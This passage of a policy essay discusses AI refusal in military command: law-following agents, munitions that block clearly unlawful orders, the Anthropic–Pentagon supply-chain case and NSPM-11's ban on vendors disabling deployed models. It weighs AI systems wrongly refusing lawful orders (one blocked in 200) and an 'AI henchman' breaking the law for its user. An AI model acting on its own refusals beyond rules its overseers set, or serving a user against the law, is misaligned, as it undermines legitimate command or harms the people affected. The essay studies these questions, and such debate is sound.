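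In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose, as a more general safeguard, that developers design AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law, even when the person instructing them wants otherwise. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law when that serves the user's interests. The threat of prison gives human henchmen some reason to hesitate but doesn't deter software, so O'Keefe and colleagues would build respect for the law into the agent and have the law place duties on it directly, without necessarily giving it rights. They consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power.

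For a simple munition, following the law could mean little more than keeping to fixed limits, such as never attacking within 300 metres of a marked clinic. An AI agent in a headquarters could go further and decline an order to list every house in a village as a target, as a decent staff officer would.

Neither would catch an unlawful attack that looks lawful in the data. A law-following agent might have recommended the strike on the school in Minab if it had relied on the same outdated records. A malicious commander could also relabel a village as a barracks. Human soldiers can be fooled by false labels too, but a soldier who arrives at the village can see the children.

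### Would a machine's refusal break the chain?

The main objection to machine refusal is that it gives a veto to something outside the chain of command. The White House defines the chain as a succession of "individuals", and nobody appointed the software to it. When a munition blocks a colonel's order, whoever wrote the blocking rule has in effect overruled the colonel, and that person may be a programmer at a private company. Unlike a soldier, a program cannot face a court-martial for refusing wrongly, and its mistake might stop every munition in the brigade during an attack. An enemy who learned the rule could also protect a missile battery by painting red crosses on it.

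This is a strong objection to a machine that forms its own view of each order, but it does not apply to every refusal. The same White House definition limits the chain to achieving "a lawful objective". An order to massacre villagers has no such objective, so a machine that blocks it usurps no legitimate authority. Armed forces also already accept equipment that will not do everything an operator wants. Warships have cut-outs that stop their guns from firing into the ship's own structure, and captains do not regard these as disobedience, because the navy chose the rule in advance and the gun only applies it.

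A refusal rule could work similarly if the department's lawyers wrote it, senior commanders approved it and officers knew about it before the mission. The rule would then be a standing order from higher up the chain. It should cover only clear cases, as a soldier's duty to refuse does.

The software would still refuse more lawful orders than criminal ones. If officers gave 10,000 lawful orders for every plainly criminal one, and the software wrongly blocked one lawful order in 200, it would block 50 lawful orders for each crime it stopped. Blocked orders should therefore go to a second officer outside the first officer's unit, who could release them but would have to record why. At a minute each, the 50 mistakes would take the second officer less than an hour to review, but a minute could be too long for a ship under missile attack. The rules could exempt defences against missiles, where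 a plainly criminal order is hard to imagine.

This arrangement guards against a murderous colonel but offers much less protection against the people Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, because a president or defence secretary could order the department to rewrite the rule or appoint a compliant second officer. A check on such leaders has to rest with someone they cannot easily replace. Congress could put the plainest prohibitions into law and require notice before anyone changes the software that enforces them. Even that would depend on engineers and officers refusing to change the software secretly.

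### When the supplier sets the limits

The United States has had a related public fight over whether an AI model's developer may restrict how the military uses it. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the appeals court's opinion.

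After his January order on "any lawful use" terms, Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

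On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems, or in its contractors' systems for the department, was a national security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The firm adds that in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

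Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Secretary did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

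The government's argument is about who commands. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarises its position that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a general, but neither voters nor generals choose a company's executives. A supplier that can veto a commander's lawful use of a weapon has taken part of the commander's authority. Contract terms also need interpreting. "Lethal autonomous warfare" might or might not include a program that ranks targets for a drone, and a commander is unlikely to be able to consult the supplier during a battle.

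Anthropic's position is that declining to sell something is different from giving orders. The company told the department its limits in advance, and the department could buy other models for the uses it excluded. Officers would keep the same authority and have one fewer tool. On this view, the Pentagon was free to end the contract but went too far by also labeling the company a risk and excluding its products from contractors' work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

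The brigade commander can plan around a limit that everyone knows before the mission, just as with a weapon's maximum range. But a company that can switch off or alter a model during the mission has a power over the battle that no lieutenant has. The prohibitions in Anthropic's contracts were mostly limits known in advance, while the court's concern about the company's influence over its models is closer to a concern about intervention during a mission.

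NSPM-11, which President Trump signed while the case was under way, deals with the second kind. The White House told agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary *can* disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* calls this the memorandum's most striking provision, because a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own even if it thought the military was using the model unsafely.

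The clause is demanding because it uses the word "capability." A company that promises not to switch off a model can still do so if the model runs on its own servers, so the safest way to comply may be to run the model on computers that the government controls. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights this requirement for contractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

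The clause does not clearly forbid a refusal rule that the government knew about and accepted when it bought the system. The military could therefore use law-following AI if officials want it. But "any lawful use" terms would discourage suppliers from adding their own limits, and the government alone would then decide how much its machines may refuse.

Preventing a company from interfering in an operation is reasonable, and most commanders would insist on it. A company's limits also protect the public only weakly, since its owners can drop them for the next contract. Congress should set the rules on lethal autonomous weapons, but it has so far left a gap that Anthropic's terms partly filled.

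The vendor clause also needs a fast procedure for faults. Suppose the maker of the brigade's munitions discovers at 03:30, half an hour before the mission starts, that the munitions mistake water tankers for radars. The maker may warn the brigade, but the clause bars it from disabling the munitions or changing their software without approval, and NSPM-11 sets no deadline for answering a request for approval. The contract should name an officer who is on duty at that hour and can ground the munitions on the maker's warning.
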